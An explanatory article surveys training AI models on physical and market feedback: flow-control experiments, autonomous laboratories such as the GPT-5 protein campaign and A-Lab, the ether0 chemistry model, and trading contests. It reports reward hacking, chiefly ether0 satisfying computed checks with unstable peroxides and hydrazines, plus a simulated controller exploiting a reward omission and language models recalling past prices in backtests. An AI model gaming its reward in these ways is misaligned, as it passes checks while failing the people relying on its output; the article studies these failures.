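They then trained a controller in a large-eddy simulation at the same Reynolds number as the tank. The controller learned the same strategy, spinning both thin cylinders at close to full speed, and the drag coefficient fell from about 1.0 to about 0.7. The simulator therefore missed nothing that changed the main result. It also gave the pressure and velocity throughout the flow, which explained why the drag fell, while the force sensor in the tank measured only the total force.

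An accurate simulation of turbulent flow can be much slower than the experiment. The simulated training took more than three weeks on 64 processor cores for 500 episodes. Each episode covered about a quarter of one vortex-shedding cycle in the wake, while a tank run covered 28 cycles. The first ten tank runs therefore covered more than twice as many cycles as the entire simulated training.

The preprint used a cruder simulation, with flow in two dimensions and a Reynolds number of 500 instead of 10,160. An episode took ten minutes on one core. The controller reached a stable result after four episodes, and the drag on the main cylinder became negative, so the water pushed it forward. This may not be a bug, because the simulated reward counted only the force on the main cylinder, while the sensor in the tank measured the force on all three cylinders together. The simulated reward therefore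 left out any drag on the thin cylinders, and more accurate physics would not have corrected that omission.

### Training in a wind tunnel

More recently, researchers have trained controllers in faster, more turbulent flows. Zhang and colleagues used the simplified car described above, which has two motorised flaps at the rear. The controller tracked the wake's movement through 64 pressure sensors on the back of the car and adjusted the flaps 100 times a second. The reward was the power saved through lower drag minus the electrical power the flaps used, both based on measurements.

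Training took 300 runs of 40 seconds, or about four hours including the computing between runs. Drag fell by 3.64%, and the flaps used 15.8% of the power saved. Earlier controllers for the same set-up, designed from simplified mathematical models, reduced drag by 0.9% to 2.0%. The researchers trained the final controller on data from wind speeds of 15 and 17 metres per second, but it also reduced drag at speeds from 6 to 36 metres per second.

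Zhang and colleagues also replayed the recorded flap movements without letting the controller react to the pressure readings. The replay did not reproduce the drag reduction, which suggests that the controller was responding to the wake from moment to moment rather than repeating a useful pattern. When they used a standard learning algorithm instead of their own, the flaps settled into nearly fixed positions and saved less.

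An ordinary simulator error could hide a reduction as small as 3.64%. If a simulator's bias varied by a few percent between flap strategies, the simulator could rank the worse strategy first. Zhang and colleagues report an uncertainty of 0.09 percentage points for their tunnel measurements, but that figure covers only the spread of the measurements, not any bias from the tunnel or the difference between their model and a full-size car.

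Avdiiv, Weiner and Steinfurth (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Separation Control in Turbulent Wind-Tunnel Flow*, used a much simpler reward. Their tunnel contains a downward ramp where the air tends to separate from the surface. Three jets near the top can blow pulses of compressed air to keep the flow attached. A sensor on the ramp detects which way the air is moving along the surface, and the controller received +1 for forward flow and −1 for backward flow.

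Each episode lasted six seconds and had 1,000 decisions, one every 6 milliseconds. The researchers compared two ways of assigning credit. One gave each decision credit for all later rewards in the episode, and the controller's behaviour was still changing considerably after 500 episodes. The other counted only the next four rewards, which roughly matches the time the air takes to respond to a pulse. That controller settled into a stable pattern after about 20 episodes, or two minutes of airflow. It kept the air at the sensor moving forward about 53% of the time, compared with about 40% for conventional regular pulses and 51% for optimised regular pulses.

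The reward in this experiment measures the direction of the flow at one point, not the drag on a vehicle. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026) describes this as common practice in flow control, where studies generally take readings from a few probes and reward a simple proxy for the engineering goal. The position of the probes affects what the controller learns.

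These experiments trained small neural networks, not language models. They were fast because the body stayed in place and only its flaps, jets or spinning cylinders changed. If a language model designed a new shape in every rollout, a person or machine would have to build and mount each one.

### Causal Chambers

A small apparatus that runs itself can make physical checks cheaper. *The Causal Chambers* (2024) describes two, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel, with public blueprints and software. Each is about the size of a desktop computer, and people can operate it remotely, according to the ETH Board's *AI in a mini-lab or putting precision to the test*. Their developer, Juan Gamella, compares their role in designing AI algorithms to that of wind tunnels in designing aircraft.

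The wind tunnel has two fans, several barometers, a hatch that lets air out, and a microphone and speaker. It records or controls 32 variables, including fan speed, electric current and air pressure. It has no force balance, so it could not score the low-drag body. The light tunnel shines a coloured light through two rotating polarisers, filters that block more or less light depending on the angle between them. It has 41 variables and a camera. An onboard computer runs the experiments without supervision and can collect millions of measurements, or tens of thousands of images, in a day.

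The physics inside the wind tunnel is simple enough that the researchers could work out which variables affect which others and confirm this with randomised experiments. They can therefore test an algorithm on real sensor data against a known answer. They do not claim that this answer is complete. For example, changes in the weather shift all the barometer readings at once, and some effects may be too weak for their experiments to detect.

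The chambers also come with simulators of varying accuracy, so researchers can compare simulated and measured results for the same settings. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) makes this comparison for the light tunnel, where the same settings do not always produce the same image. The deterministic simulator removes this variation, which helps researchers tell whether an algorithm fails because of noise in the real data or for some other reason.

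*CIDER-FM* (2026) tried seven combinations of experimental data in the light tunnel's simulator, chose one, and then evaluated it on real measurements. Because the real measurements played no part in the choice, picking the highest score could not inflate the results on them. *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable* (2026) used a newer version of the tunnel to test a statistical method on 20 sets of 5,000 training measurements, with 500 more in each set held back for testing.

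The original paper suggests reinforcement learning as another use, but there seems to be no published study in which a language-model agent runs a chamber. Agents usually run experiments in software. In *CausaLab* (2026), agents investigate a synthetic laboratory whose hidden rules change in every episode, so they can't succeed by recalling facts from training. In *an ai scientist benchmark* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, an agent gets three to six simulated instruments and up to 24 hours to work out a theory of a virtual world. ARIA started with simulated instruments to avoid the difficulty of connecting the agent to real ones.

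A chamber could give such an agent real measurements, but a language model has probably read about the laws of light and air pressure that govern it. A developer could get around this by using the onboard computer to create relationships that no textbook describes, then asking an agent to discover them. The computer can make one variable depend on another, for instance by adjusting the fans in response to a pressure reading.

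### When simulation is good enough

Simulators can train controllers that work on real machines, including very complex ones. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network in simulation to control the 19 magnetic coils of TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion device that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. They then ran the network on the real machine without further training, and it held the plasma in several shapes and kept two separate plasmas in place at once.

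The task was to control the plasma's position, shape and current, which depend mainly on magnetic forces that physicists understand well, so the simulator did not have to reproduce everything that happens in a plasma. Where the researchers did not know a plasma property precisely, they varied it between training episodes, within ranges based on past experiments. They also simulated sensor noise and delays, and the power supplies that drive the coils.

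Varying a simulator's settings makes its errors harder to exploit. A trick that works only for one value of an uncertain property fails in many episodes, so it earns less reward on average, like the unreliable trigger in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. But this does not help with errors that are present at every setting. Degrave and colleagues dealt with some of these by adding penalties and ending episodes early to keep the controller away from conditions where they knew the simulator was unreliable.

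The controller also received new measurements from the real plasma 10,000 times a second, so it could correct for small differences between the simulation and the machine. A body with a fixed shape can't adjust like this when its real drag is higher than the simulator predicted.

Even with feedback, the original method left some errors, including a persistent offset in the plasma current. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), Tracey and colleagues set out to fix this and other weaknesses. Their changes to the training improved the accuracy of the plasma's shape by up to 65% in simulation, and tests on TCV supported the simulated results.

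Zhang and colleagues say that developers have widely used transfer from simulation in robotics and plasma control, but that it remains very difficult for highly turbulent flows. Training needs a simulator that is both accurate and fast, which is hard to achieve for turbulence. In the cylinder work, the accurate simulation took over three weeks, while the fast one ran at a Reynolds number about 20 times too low.

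A less detailed simulation may be enough to train a controller. Font, Alcántara-Ávila and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning for active flow control in a turbulent separation bubble*, trained a controller on a coarse mesh and tested it on a fine one. It still worked, provided that the coarse mesh captured the main features of the flow. On the fine mesh, it shrank the region of separated flow by 9.0%, compared with 6.8% for regular pulses. Training on the coarse mesh takes much less computation, but both meshes are simulated, so the test can't reveal an error they share.

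## How do automated laboratories turn experiments into a training signal?

Robots can already make each design when the designs are mixtures of liquids or powders, whereas building a new body for every wind-tunnel rollout would be slow. A self-driving laboratory is a set of robots and instruments that makes a sample, measures it and passes the result to software, which chooses the next sample. Ding and colleagues trace the idea to the "Robot Scientist", which ran such a loop for yeast genetics in 2004.

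### One cycle from recipe to score

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a loop that connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 had to find a mixture for cell-free protein synthesis that made a standard test protein at the lowest cost per gram. Cell-free synthesis makes proteins with the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. The mixture contains this bacterial extract (called lysate), DNA that encodes the protein, and many salts, sugars and other ingredients.

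GPT-5 began each cycle by writing recipes for a plastic plate with 384 small wells. A plate held 78 recipes, each repeated in four wells, and the remaining wells held controls and reference samples. A program then checked whether each recipe used available ingredients in volumes the robots could dispense. Some recipes failed this check, so the researchers asked GPT-5 for twice as many as they needed.

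Robots filled each well with 20 microlitres of liquid and usually kept the plate at 30 °C for 20 hours. The test protein glows green under blue light, so an instrument could estimate the amount in each well from the brightness. Every plate also included purified protein at 15 known concentrations. The software fitted a curve to those readings, leaving out the outliers, and used it to convert the brightness of the other wells into grams per litre.

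The last step was a division:

cost per gram = cost of the mixture per litre ÷ grams of protein per litre

A litre of the best published mixture, from Olsen and colleagues in 2025, cost $1,676 and made 2.4 grams, or $698 per gram. GPT-5 received the measured yields in a data file, looked for patterns and wrote the next batch of recipes.

Errors can enter at any of these steps. In the first plates, yields from wells with the same recipe often varied by more than 40%. The notes GPT-5 generated included criticism of this variation, and the staff diluted some ingredients and replaced others that were clogging or settling out. The typical variation fell to 17%. Averaging four wells halves that to about 8.5%, so a difference of a few percent between two recipes could still be noise.

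Some errors affect a whole plate. When the laboratory was busy, plates sometimes stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours, and others had six hours with shaking. Recipes on the same plate share such conditions, so it is safer to compare them with each other than with recipes on another plate. From the fourth of the six rounds, GPT-5 also received the actual incubation times and a record of any dispensing errors.

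A measurement can also be accurate but taken on the wrong sample. In one plate, a unit-conversion error in GPT-5's code meant that each well received only two of its recipe's added ingredients, both sugars. The wells made no protein. That reading was accurate, but it was not evidence about the recipes GPT-5 had meant to test. Smith and colleagues found fundamental flaws of this kind in only two of 480 plates.

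### Choosing the next experiment or changing the model

A laboratory can use its scores in two ways. In the loop that Smith and colleagues describe, GPT-5 reads the results and uses them to design the next batch. This requires no change to its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, so a copy of GPT-5 without the data file would have no information about the campaign. Many self-driving laboratories use a statistical model for this step instead of a language model. They fit it to the results so far and use it to choose the next sample, weighing how good the predicted result is against how much information the measurement would provide.

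Reinforcement learning would use the same scores to change the model's weights. Each recipe on a plate could count as one rollout, and the training algorithm would compare its cost per gram with the plate's average. An error shared by the whole plate, such as one from a balance that reads 2% low, would then cancel. Smith and colleagues say the laboratory produced almost 150,000 data points in six months, enough to support reinforcement learning. The cost reduction they report does not depend on whether the data could be used this way.

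Whether a score goes into a data file or into the model's weights matters most when the score is wrong. A false accept in the data file may waste a few plates, but later measurements can correct it while the campaign is still running. If the same error is trained into the weights, it can affect what the model proposes in other tasks, including tasks where no laboratory will check the answer. However, only a change to the weights could give a model the general feel for chemistry that some companies hope to produce.

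Periodic Labs, a start-up that launched in 2025, plans to train models this way. The company describes its plan as "a physical reward function" in which "the ground truth is the experiment" (quoted in Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*). In its launch statement, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), the company says that its laboratories will produce data that exists nowhere else, including failed experiments, which scientists seldom publish. Reinforcement learning needs these failures to compare with the successes.

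One of Periodic Labs' targets is a superconductor that works at higher temperatures than those known today. Superconductors carry electricity with no resistance. Co-founder Ekin Dogus Cubuk names new superconductors as a goal in Physics Today's *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI*. According to a16z's *Investing in Periodic Labs*, robots will mix and heat powders to search for superconductors, magnets and heat shields. The investment firm a16z led the company's $300 million funding round, according to Datamation's *Periodic Labs Powers Up for 'Scientific AI Advances'*, so it has a financial interest in the company.

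The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality* compares Periodic with Radical AI, which has a similar plan and a contract with the US Air Force to develop alloys for hypersonic flight. These are all stated goals. The money and the contract show that serious buyers think the approach could work, but showing that it works would take a model that proposes better materials after training on measurements than it did before.

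A model that designs superconductors can be trained more cheaply with predictions than with laboratory measurements. *Discovering Out-of-Distribution Superconductors via Reinforcement Learning and Model Merging* (Tung, Gunn and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator of materials whose reward came from a neural network, which predicted the temperature below which each material would become a superconductor. But the generator can earn a high reward from a material that the network misjudges. Rewarding it for laboratory measurements instead would avoid the network's errors but introduce experimental ones. For example, an impurity could cause a drop in electrical resistance that is mistaken for superconductivity.

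### What the protein campaign achieved

OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) announced a 40% reduction in the cost of making the protein. The main search tested 29,527 recipes over six rounds, and the whole project tested about 36,000. The researchers retested a varied selection of the best recipes in larger plates and in 2-millilitre tubes, the vessel Olsen and colleagues had used. The published comparison uses the tube results.

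| Mixture | Cost per gram in tubes | Yield in tubes (g/L) | Yield in 384-well plates (g/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsen and colleagues' best | $698 | 2.39 | about 0.25 |
| Lowest cost in tubes | $422 | 3.04 | 0.29 |
| Good in both | $430 | 3.04 | 0.72 |
| Highest yield in 384-well plates | $466 | 2.77 | 0.78 |

As with the 1,000 simulated designs, the best of nearly 30,000 noisy scores is almost certainly better than the true value, so the retested $422 is more believable than the best figure from the original screen would have been. It may still be slightly too low, since it is also the lowest of several retested values.

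The table also shows a proxy gap, meaning that a model trained on the small-well plates would learn to do well in plates but not necessarily in tubes. Yields in the small wells were far lower than in tubes, probably because less oxygen reached the liquid. Smith and colleagues list six top mixtures, and the two that were cheapest in tubes had the lowest yields of the six in the small wells. A reward based only on the small wells would therefore have favoured the $466 mixture over the $422 one. Six mixtures are too few to show how often the two tests disagree, and some small-well readings varied widely. The highest was 0.78 grams per litre, with a standard deviation of 0.58.

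GPT-5's contribution to the improvement is harder to determine. After the third round, the staff switched to a different DNA template and improved the lysate preparation. They then gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper by Olsen and colleagues. Costs and yields improved sharply in the next round, but the effects of these changes can't be separated because they were all introduced at once. The baseline figures also come from Olsen and colleagues' publication, so differences between the two laboratories could explain part of the gap.

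Based on the published costs, the winning mixture costs about $1,283 per litre ($422 per gram × 3.04 grams per litre), which is $393 less than the earlier one. The cost of reagents, meaning everything except lysate and DNA, fell from $60 to $26 per gram of protein, or from about $144 to $79 per litre, a saving of $65. The other $328 or so came from using less lysate and DNA. The robots added the same volume of both to every well, so these amounts were set in the protocol, which Ginkgo's staff wrote, and GPT-5 did not vary them between recipes. GPT-5's recipes still produced more protein from less of these two ingredients, which were the most expensive. The higher yield accounts for nearly half of the fall in cost per gram.

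Smith and colleagues also tried one of the new mixtures on twelve other proteins. Six had high enough yields to show up in a standard gel test, and a more sensitive test detected nine. The reward had measured the yield of a single, well-behaved protein, so unsurprisingly the mixture needs more work for others.

The project included a small comparison between the laboratory and a language-model judge. In the first three rounds, a model playing the role of a senior scientist scored GPT-5's designs before the robots ran any of them. The best recipes came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling in the two rounds when designs were picked at random. The researchers could not establish that the judge's scores predicted the results.

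### The measured result and its explanation

GPT-5 also wrote explanations for the results. In the final round, recipes with spermidine, an inexpensive chemical found in living cells, had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without it. GPT-5 attributed the difference to spermidine stabilising DNA, RNA and the machinery that builds proteins. Smith and colleagues call its explanations plausible but say they need further experiments.

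The yields can't show whether spermidine helps, because GPT-5 chose which recipes would contain it. If GPT-5 tended to add spermidine to recipes that were already good, their median yield would be higher even if spermidine did nothing. The same problem applies to adenosine, another ingredient associated with a doubling of the median yield. A direct test would use one recipe and leave spermidine out of a randomly chosen half of the wells. A lower yield in those wells would show that spermidine helps, but finding out whether it works by stabilising RNA would require measuring the RNA.

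The gap that Ding and colleagues point out between a result and its explanation affects training because the advantage applies to the whole rollout, including the reasoning the model wrote before its recipe. If a recipe works, training also makes the explanation more likely, whether or not it is right. A developer who wants correct explanations needs to reward something else too, such as correct predictions about experiments that would come out differently if the explanation were wrong.

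An assay also measures only what its instrument can detect. The plate reader measured green light, so protein that misfolded and didn't glow would count as missing, and an ingredient that glowed green by itself could count as protein. The laboratory read each plate before incubation to check that the reference samples and lysate were there, and that reading could also expose a glowing ingredient. The score doesn't reflect whether a mixture spoils quickly in storage or is hard to purify. The cost per gram covers ingredients but not labour or equipment.

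### A search for a memory material

Materials scientists have used self-driving laboratories for longer, mostly with statistical models choosing the experiments. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems, most of them for computational work, and found nine that ran a closed loop without human decisions. Seven of those only re-ran experiments mechanically, and the developers of an eighth claimed more but had no external check. The ninth, a materials system called CAMEO, was the only one whose loop included a measurement with outside validation.

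In 2020, Gilad Kusne and colleagues used an algorithm called CAMEO to look for a phase-change material, which stores data by switching between a crystalline and a glassy state. They wanted the mixture of germanium, antimony and tellurium whose optical properties changed most between the two states. They had already made the samples, 177 spots of different composition on a single wafer, and CAMEO chose which spot to examine next with a powerful X-ray source. After each measurement, it updated a map of which crystal structure appeared at which composition, then picked a spot either to improve the map or to look for a large optical change. It found the best composition after 19 cycles in about 10 hours, while measuring every spot would have taken about 90.

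The X-rays helped CAMEO search for a property that the researchers could confirm separately, and the researchers then made and tested the material. Misreading one X-ray pattern could have sent the search to a less useful spot, but it could not have made a poor material perform well in the later tests.

### A-Lab and the wrong verdict on a real sample

The dispute over A-Lab shows that a16z overstates the case when it says that someone who predicts a material's properties and then makes it knows definitively whether the prediction was right. A-Lab is a self-driving laboratory in Berkeley, California, that makes inorganic powders. Its software drew on published syntheses to propose recipes for compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Robots then mixed the ingredients and heated them in furnaces. If a recipe failed, the software used the result to choose another. In 2023 Szymanski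 and colleagues reported in *Nature* that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and they described the compounds as new.

X-ray diffraction decided which attempts had succeeded. The atoms in a crystal form evenly spaced layers, and X-rays reflected from successive layers reinforce each other only at angles that satisfy Bragg's law, which in its simplest form is

λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength of the X-rays, d the distance between layers, and θ the angle between the beam and the layers. A powder therefore produces peaks at particular angles, and chemists identify its compounds from the positions and heights of the peaks.

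Compounds that had never been made had no measured X-ray diffraction patterns, so A-Lab's software used patterns computed from their predicted crystal structures. A machine-learning model estimated which compounds each powder contained, and a second program adjusted the details of the structures until the computed pattern fitted the one measured from the powder as closely as possible. An attempt passed if the target compound made up most of the powder.

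In a 2024 paper in *PRX Energy*, Leeman and colleagues re-examined the published patterns and concluded that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. Their main objection was that the calculations assumed each metal in a compound occupies its own set of positions in the crystal, while in a real powder, two similar metals often share the same positions at random. This disorder barely changes the distances between layers, so most of the peaks appear where the ordered compound would have them. The ordered compound mainly adds some extra peaks, which can be weak, so their absence may barely affect the overall fit that a program optimizes. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that were already known, and found that automated fitting of powder patterns was not yet reliable.

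The A-Lab team defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do, while accepting that a person could analyse the patterns better. That is a reasonable defence of the robots, which did plan and carry out the syntheses, but it does not support the claim that the compounds were new. Ding and colleagues similarly conclude from the episode that such a laboratory's success depends on reliably identifying what it has made.

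The powders were real and the X-ray readings may have been accurate. The mistake was in the last step of the measurement, the rule for deciding whether a pattern counted as a pass. Making the same powder again would have produced much the same pattern and the same verdict, so the error was a bias. It also varied by target, and compounds containing two similar metals were most likely to pass when they shouldn't have. A model trained on these verdicts could have learned to propose more of these compounds, since they are easy to make and the software would have accepted them.

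Each protein plate included samples of known content to guard against this kind of error. A materials laboratory could similarly run known disordered compounds through its own software and count how many are misclassified as ordered. It could also use a second instrument, such as one that uses neutrons, which can distinguish some pairs of metals that are almost indistinguishable with X-rays.

### A chemistry model trained on computed checks

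In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to change a language model's weights, but ran no new experiments. They developed the 24-billion-parameter model, ether0, at FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco. They trained it on 640,730 questions about molecules, which it answered by writing out a chemical structure.

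They describe the questions as experimentally grounded, since they tried to use only molecules that chemists had actually made, but the rewards were all computed. For properties that no program predicts accurately, such as scent, the model chose from several molecules, and the verifier compared its choice with a stored experimental result. This is a solution-fixed verifier, even though the stored answer came from a laboratory. Other questions asked for a new molecule. If the molecule had to be more soluble in water, a machine-learning model predicted its solubility. If it had to have a given formula, a program counted the atoms.

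The model satisfied these checks with molecules that chemists would not want. To reach the required number of oxygen atoms, it added peroxides, which contain two bonded oxygen atoms and tend to be unstable. To raise solubility, it added hydrazines, which contain two bonded nitrogen atoms. Narayanan and colleagues tried to screen out such answers with handwritten rules, machine-learning models and a standard drug-likeness score, but report that all of these were open to reward hacking.

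Laboratory tests would not have caught all of these tricks. The peroxide answers did contain the right number of oxygen atoms, and adding a hydrazine may well make a real molecule more soluble, so even a perfect measurement of solubility could have rewarded adding one. The checks left out everything else that people want from a molecule, such as being stable, safe and possible to make. A robot that had to synthesise each answer would at least have failed on the ones that can't be made, even if nobody had written that requirement into the checks.

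Narayanan and colleagues eventually checked answers against a list of known parts. To build it, they recorded every ring and every small neighbourhood of atoms in a large collection of molecules that chemists had made. An answer passed only if all its rings and neighbourhoods were on the list. They found this check essential, but it rejects any molecule with a ring that does not appear in their sources, however good the molecule is. The list limits the model as a stored answer does, but much less, because the model can still combine known parts in new ways.

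The model's answers then contained too many nitro groups, which drug designers prefer to avoid but which the list allowed because they are common in chemistry. For several tasks, the researchers removed such answers from the examples they used between two stages of training. In the last 50 of the 434 steps of the final stage, they also gave a bonus to correct answers that had neither nitro groups nor any of five other unwanted features. Each of these repairs depended on a chemist recognising what was wrong with the output.

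One of the graders also scored lower than the model on a related test. In one task, ether0 had to propose a chemical reaction that would produce a given molecule, and a program called the Molecular Transformer judged whether it would. In a separate test of predicting reaction products, ether0 reached 70% accuracy and the Molecular Transformer 64.1%. The reactions in the two tasks differ, so the grader may have been more accurate on the ones it had to judge. But when a model predicts reactions better than its grader does, the grader will reject some correct answers, and only running the reactions can show which ones.

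Computed checks gave ether0 far more practice than a laboratory could have. In its final training stage alone, they scored about 1.3 million rollouts in four days, while the protein laboratory tested 36,000 recipes in six months.

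## Can live trading results tell a good model from a lucky one?

Markets provide new prices all day, while a robotic laboratory has to make a sample before scoring it. A developer can give a model a trading account and use the profit or loss as its score, but luck affects that score much more than it affects a drag reading or a protein yield.

### The case for profit as a reward

JonLuca begins with the difficulty of designing rewards. A developer who trains a robot hand to rotate a cube has to decide how much partial progress is worth, and if the reward is poorly chosen, the hand can learn to spin its fingers uselessly. He argues that markets avoid this problem because money is already the measure of success. Yet he names net present value, profit, and the Sharpe ratio (which compares profit with risk) as possible rewards. These can rank the same strategies differently, so the developer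 still has to choose a reward, how long to trade, and how much the model may borrow.

A live market is also attractive because nobody knows tomorrow's prices, so a model can't have memorized them. However, training takes many thousands of rollouts, and a developer who can't wait for that many trades to finish will use past prices instead, which lets the model learn which stocks went up.

JonLuca's most distinctive argument is that a market corrects its own exploits, which a wind tunnel or an answer key can't do. A bug in a simulator keeps rewarding the agent until someone fixes it. In a market, an agent that finds an asset cheaper on one exchange than on another can buy on the first and sell on the second, but its own trades push the two prices together. Other traders who notice the gap close it faster.

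Markets can be slow to correct mispriced shares. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) cites research showing that share prices keep drifting for weeks after companies announce their earnings. It also cites a finding that GPT's ratings of headlines published after its training period predict the drift that follows the news, especially for small companies. Other traders also have little reason to react to a small account, so a test with $10,000 shows how a strategy performs at current prices, but not how the market would respond to the same strategy with $100 million.

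Trading results also go out of date quickly because markets adapt. A body with low drag will still have it next year, but a strategy that made money without luck may stop working once other people copy it.

JonLuca also says that a market "exposes overfitting instantly", meaning that a strategy fitted to chance patterns in past data fails as soon as it trades live. How quickly it fails depends on how much of each result is luck.

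### How long skill takes to show

The usual measure of a trading record is the annual Sharpe ratio:

S = (average yearly return − return on cash) ÷ standard deviation of yearly returns

A strategy that beats cash by 10% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 1. Doubling every bet with money borrowed at the cash rate doubles both numbers and leaves the ratio unchanged.

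Suppose the returns of different years are independent. Over T years, the average return then has a standard error of σ ÷ √T, where σ is the yearly standard deviation. Dividing the average return above cash by this standard error gives t, the number of standard errors that separate the record from zero:

t = S × √T

Statisticians often take a t-statistic of 2 as the threshold for a convincing result, since a trader with no skill exceeds it only about 2% of the time. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs four years to reach it. The right-hand column below gives the chance that each strategy beats cash over 17 days, the length of a contest described later in this section.

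| True annual Sharpe ratio | Time until t is about 2 | Chance of beating cash over 17 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no skill) | Never, except by luck | 50% |
| 0.5 | 16 years | 54% |
| 1 | 4 years | 59% |
| 2 | 1 year | 67% |
| 3 | 5 months | 74% |
| 9.3 | 17 days | 98% |

A good strategy with a ratio of 1 therefore earns less than cash in about four 17-day contests out of ten. The four-year figure is optimistic, because luck will still leave half of such strategies below the threshold then. It takes about eight years for 80% of them to pass.

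Recording the balance every minute instead of every year does not help. If a year contains n periods, the average return per period is n times smaller but its standard deviation is only √n times smaller, so the Sharpe ratio per period is S ÷ √n. Over T years there are nT periods, and multiplying by √(nT) gives S × √T again. Making many unrelated bets at once does help. A model with the same small edge in 100 independent markets has ten times the Sharpe ratio it has in one, so it needs a hundredth of the time. Independent markets are hard to find, though, since most shares tend to fall together in a crash.

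Other traders' reactions can erase an edge before there is enough data to confirm it. If an edge with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 disappears after two years, the t-statistic reaches about 1.4 on average and then stops growing, so it may never be possible to confirm that it was real.

### Choosing the best of many backtests

A backtest uses past prices, so it can cover ten years of trading in seconds. It is also easy to repeat with slightly different rules, and with enough repeats, one version can do well by luck.

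Suppose a developer tests strategies that have no skill on five years of prices. Their measured Sharpe ratios will vary by luck, with a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √5, or about 0.45. On average, the best of ten will have a ratio of about 0.7, the best of 100 about 1.1, and the best of 1,000 about 1.45. A ratio of 1.45 over five years has a t-statistic of 3.24, which would be very convincing if it came from the only strategy anyone had tried. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that trying a fairly small number of variants can produce an impressive backtest, and notes that most analysts and academics rarely report how many they tried.

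This is the same effect as choosing the best of 1,000 simulated designs. Rerunning the backtest can't reveal it because the past prices don't change.

Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, measured how much backtests overstate results by studying 888 trading algorithms from Quantopian, an online platform that later closed. Each algorithm had at least six months of performance on prices from outside its backtest. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. The more backtests a developer had run, the larger the gap between the backtest and the later result.

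But six months is a short test. Over half a year, luck alone gives the annual Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of about 1.4, so even a perfect backtest would have predicted the later results poorly. Luck probably isn't the whole explanation. Wiecki and colleagues also trained machine-learning models on many features of each backtest, and the models explained 17% of the variation in held-out data. Volatility and the largest fall from a peak were more useful predictors than the Sharpe ratio. Some of this predictive power may come from trading styles that happened to suit those months.

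In the forum discussion of the paper, Wiecki advised users to set aside the most recent six months of prices, run the finished strategy on them once, and drop the idea if it failed. Adjusting the strategy and testing it again on those months makes them part of the backtest.

### Models that remember the prices

Even a single backtest of a language model can mislead. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* gives the example of asking a model in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020. The model was trained on text about that month's market crash, so it may be recalling what happened rather than predicting it. This is look-ahead bias, the use of information that nobody had at the time of the trade.

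A conventional trading program has this bias only if its developer feeds it later data by mistake, but a language model carries later data in its weights. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4o recalled closing values of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with less than 1% error for dates within its training period and far larger errors for later dates. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) explains that the bias can also arise when a model searches a collection of documents and retrieves one written after the simulated trade.

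*Profit Mirage* (2025) compares how five trading agents that used GPT-4o performed before and after October 2023, when the model's training data ends. All five did much worse in the later period. The Sharpe ratio of TradingAgents, a multi-agent system, fell by 55.68% even though market conditions were comparable.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* cautions that such a comparison can't separate leakage from skill by itself, because a real edge might have faded or the later months might have suited the strategies less well. The five agents' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they all used the same underlying model. Still, the recall experiment shows that GPT-4o had the information it would need to cheat.

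Testing a model only on dates after its training data ends ensures that it hasn't already seen the prices. StockBench, a benchmark that does this with prices from March to July 2025, found that most language-model agents failed to beat buying and holding the shares, according to *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). But the usable history starts again with every new model. A model released six months after its training data ends has only six months of unseen prices, while a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about four years of results to be distinguished from luck. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) cites evidence that short test periods make language-model strategies look better than they are.

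The date a model's knowledge ends is also uncertain. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* reports that models sometimes have specific knowledge of events after their stated cutoff. *FINCOSMOS* cites work showing that a model's effective knowledge can also end months before the date its vendor gives.

### Alpha Arena

Live trading solves the leakage problem, because prices that do not exist yet cannot be in a model's training data. The best-known live test is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1. In its first season, from 18 October to 3 November 2025, six language models each traded cryptocurrency perpetual futures with $10,000 of real money. These contracts let a trader bet on a coin's price rising or falling, usually with leverage, which makes the bet larger than the money behind it.

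Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes a test in which six models traded with the same instructions and data. Every two or three minutes, each model received recent prices, trading volumes and the state of its account. It returned a trade or a decision to hold, along with a short justification, a confidence score and a plan for closing the position. The models received no news and no record of their earlier decisions.

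One of Claude's trades shows how much leverage matters. On the second day, with an account worth about $10,259, Claude bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026, a position of about $67,000. Less than 16 hours later, the price reached $111,000, Claude's planned selling price. Bitcoin's 2.8% rise increased the account by about 18% before fees, but Claude still finished the season with a heavy loss.

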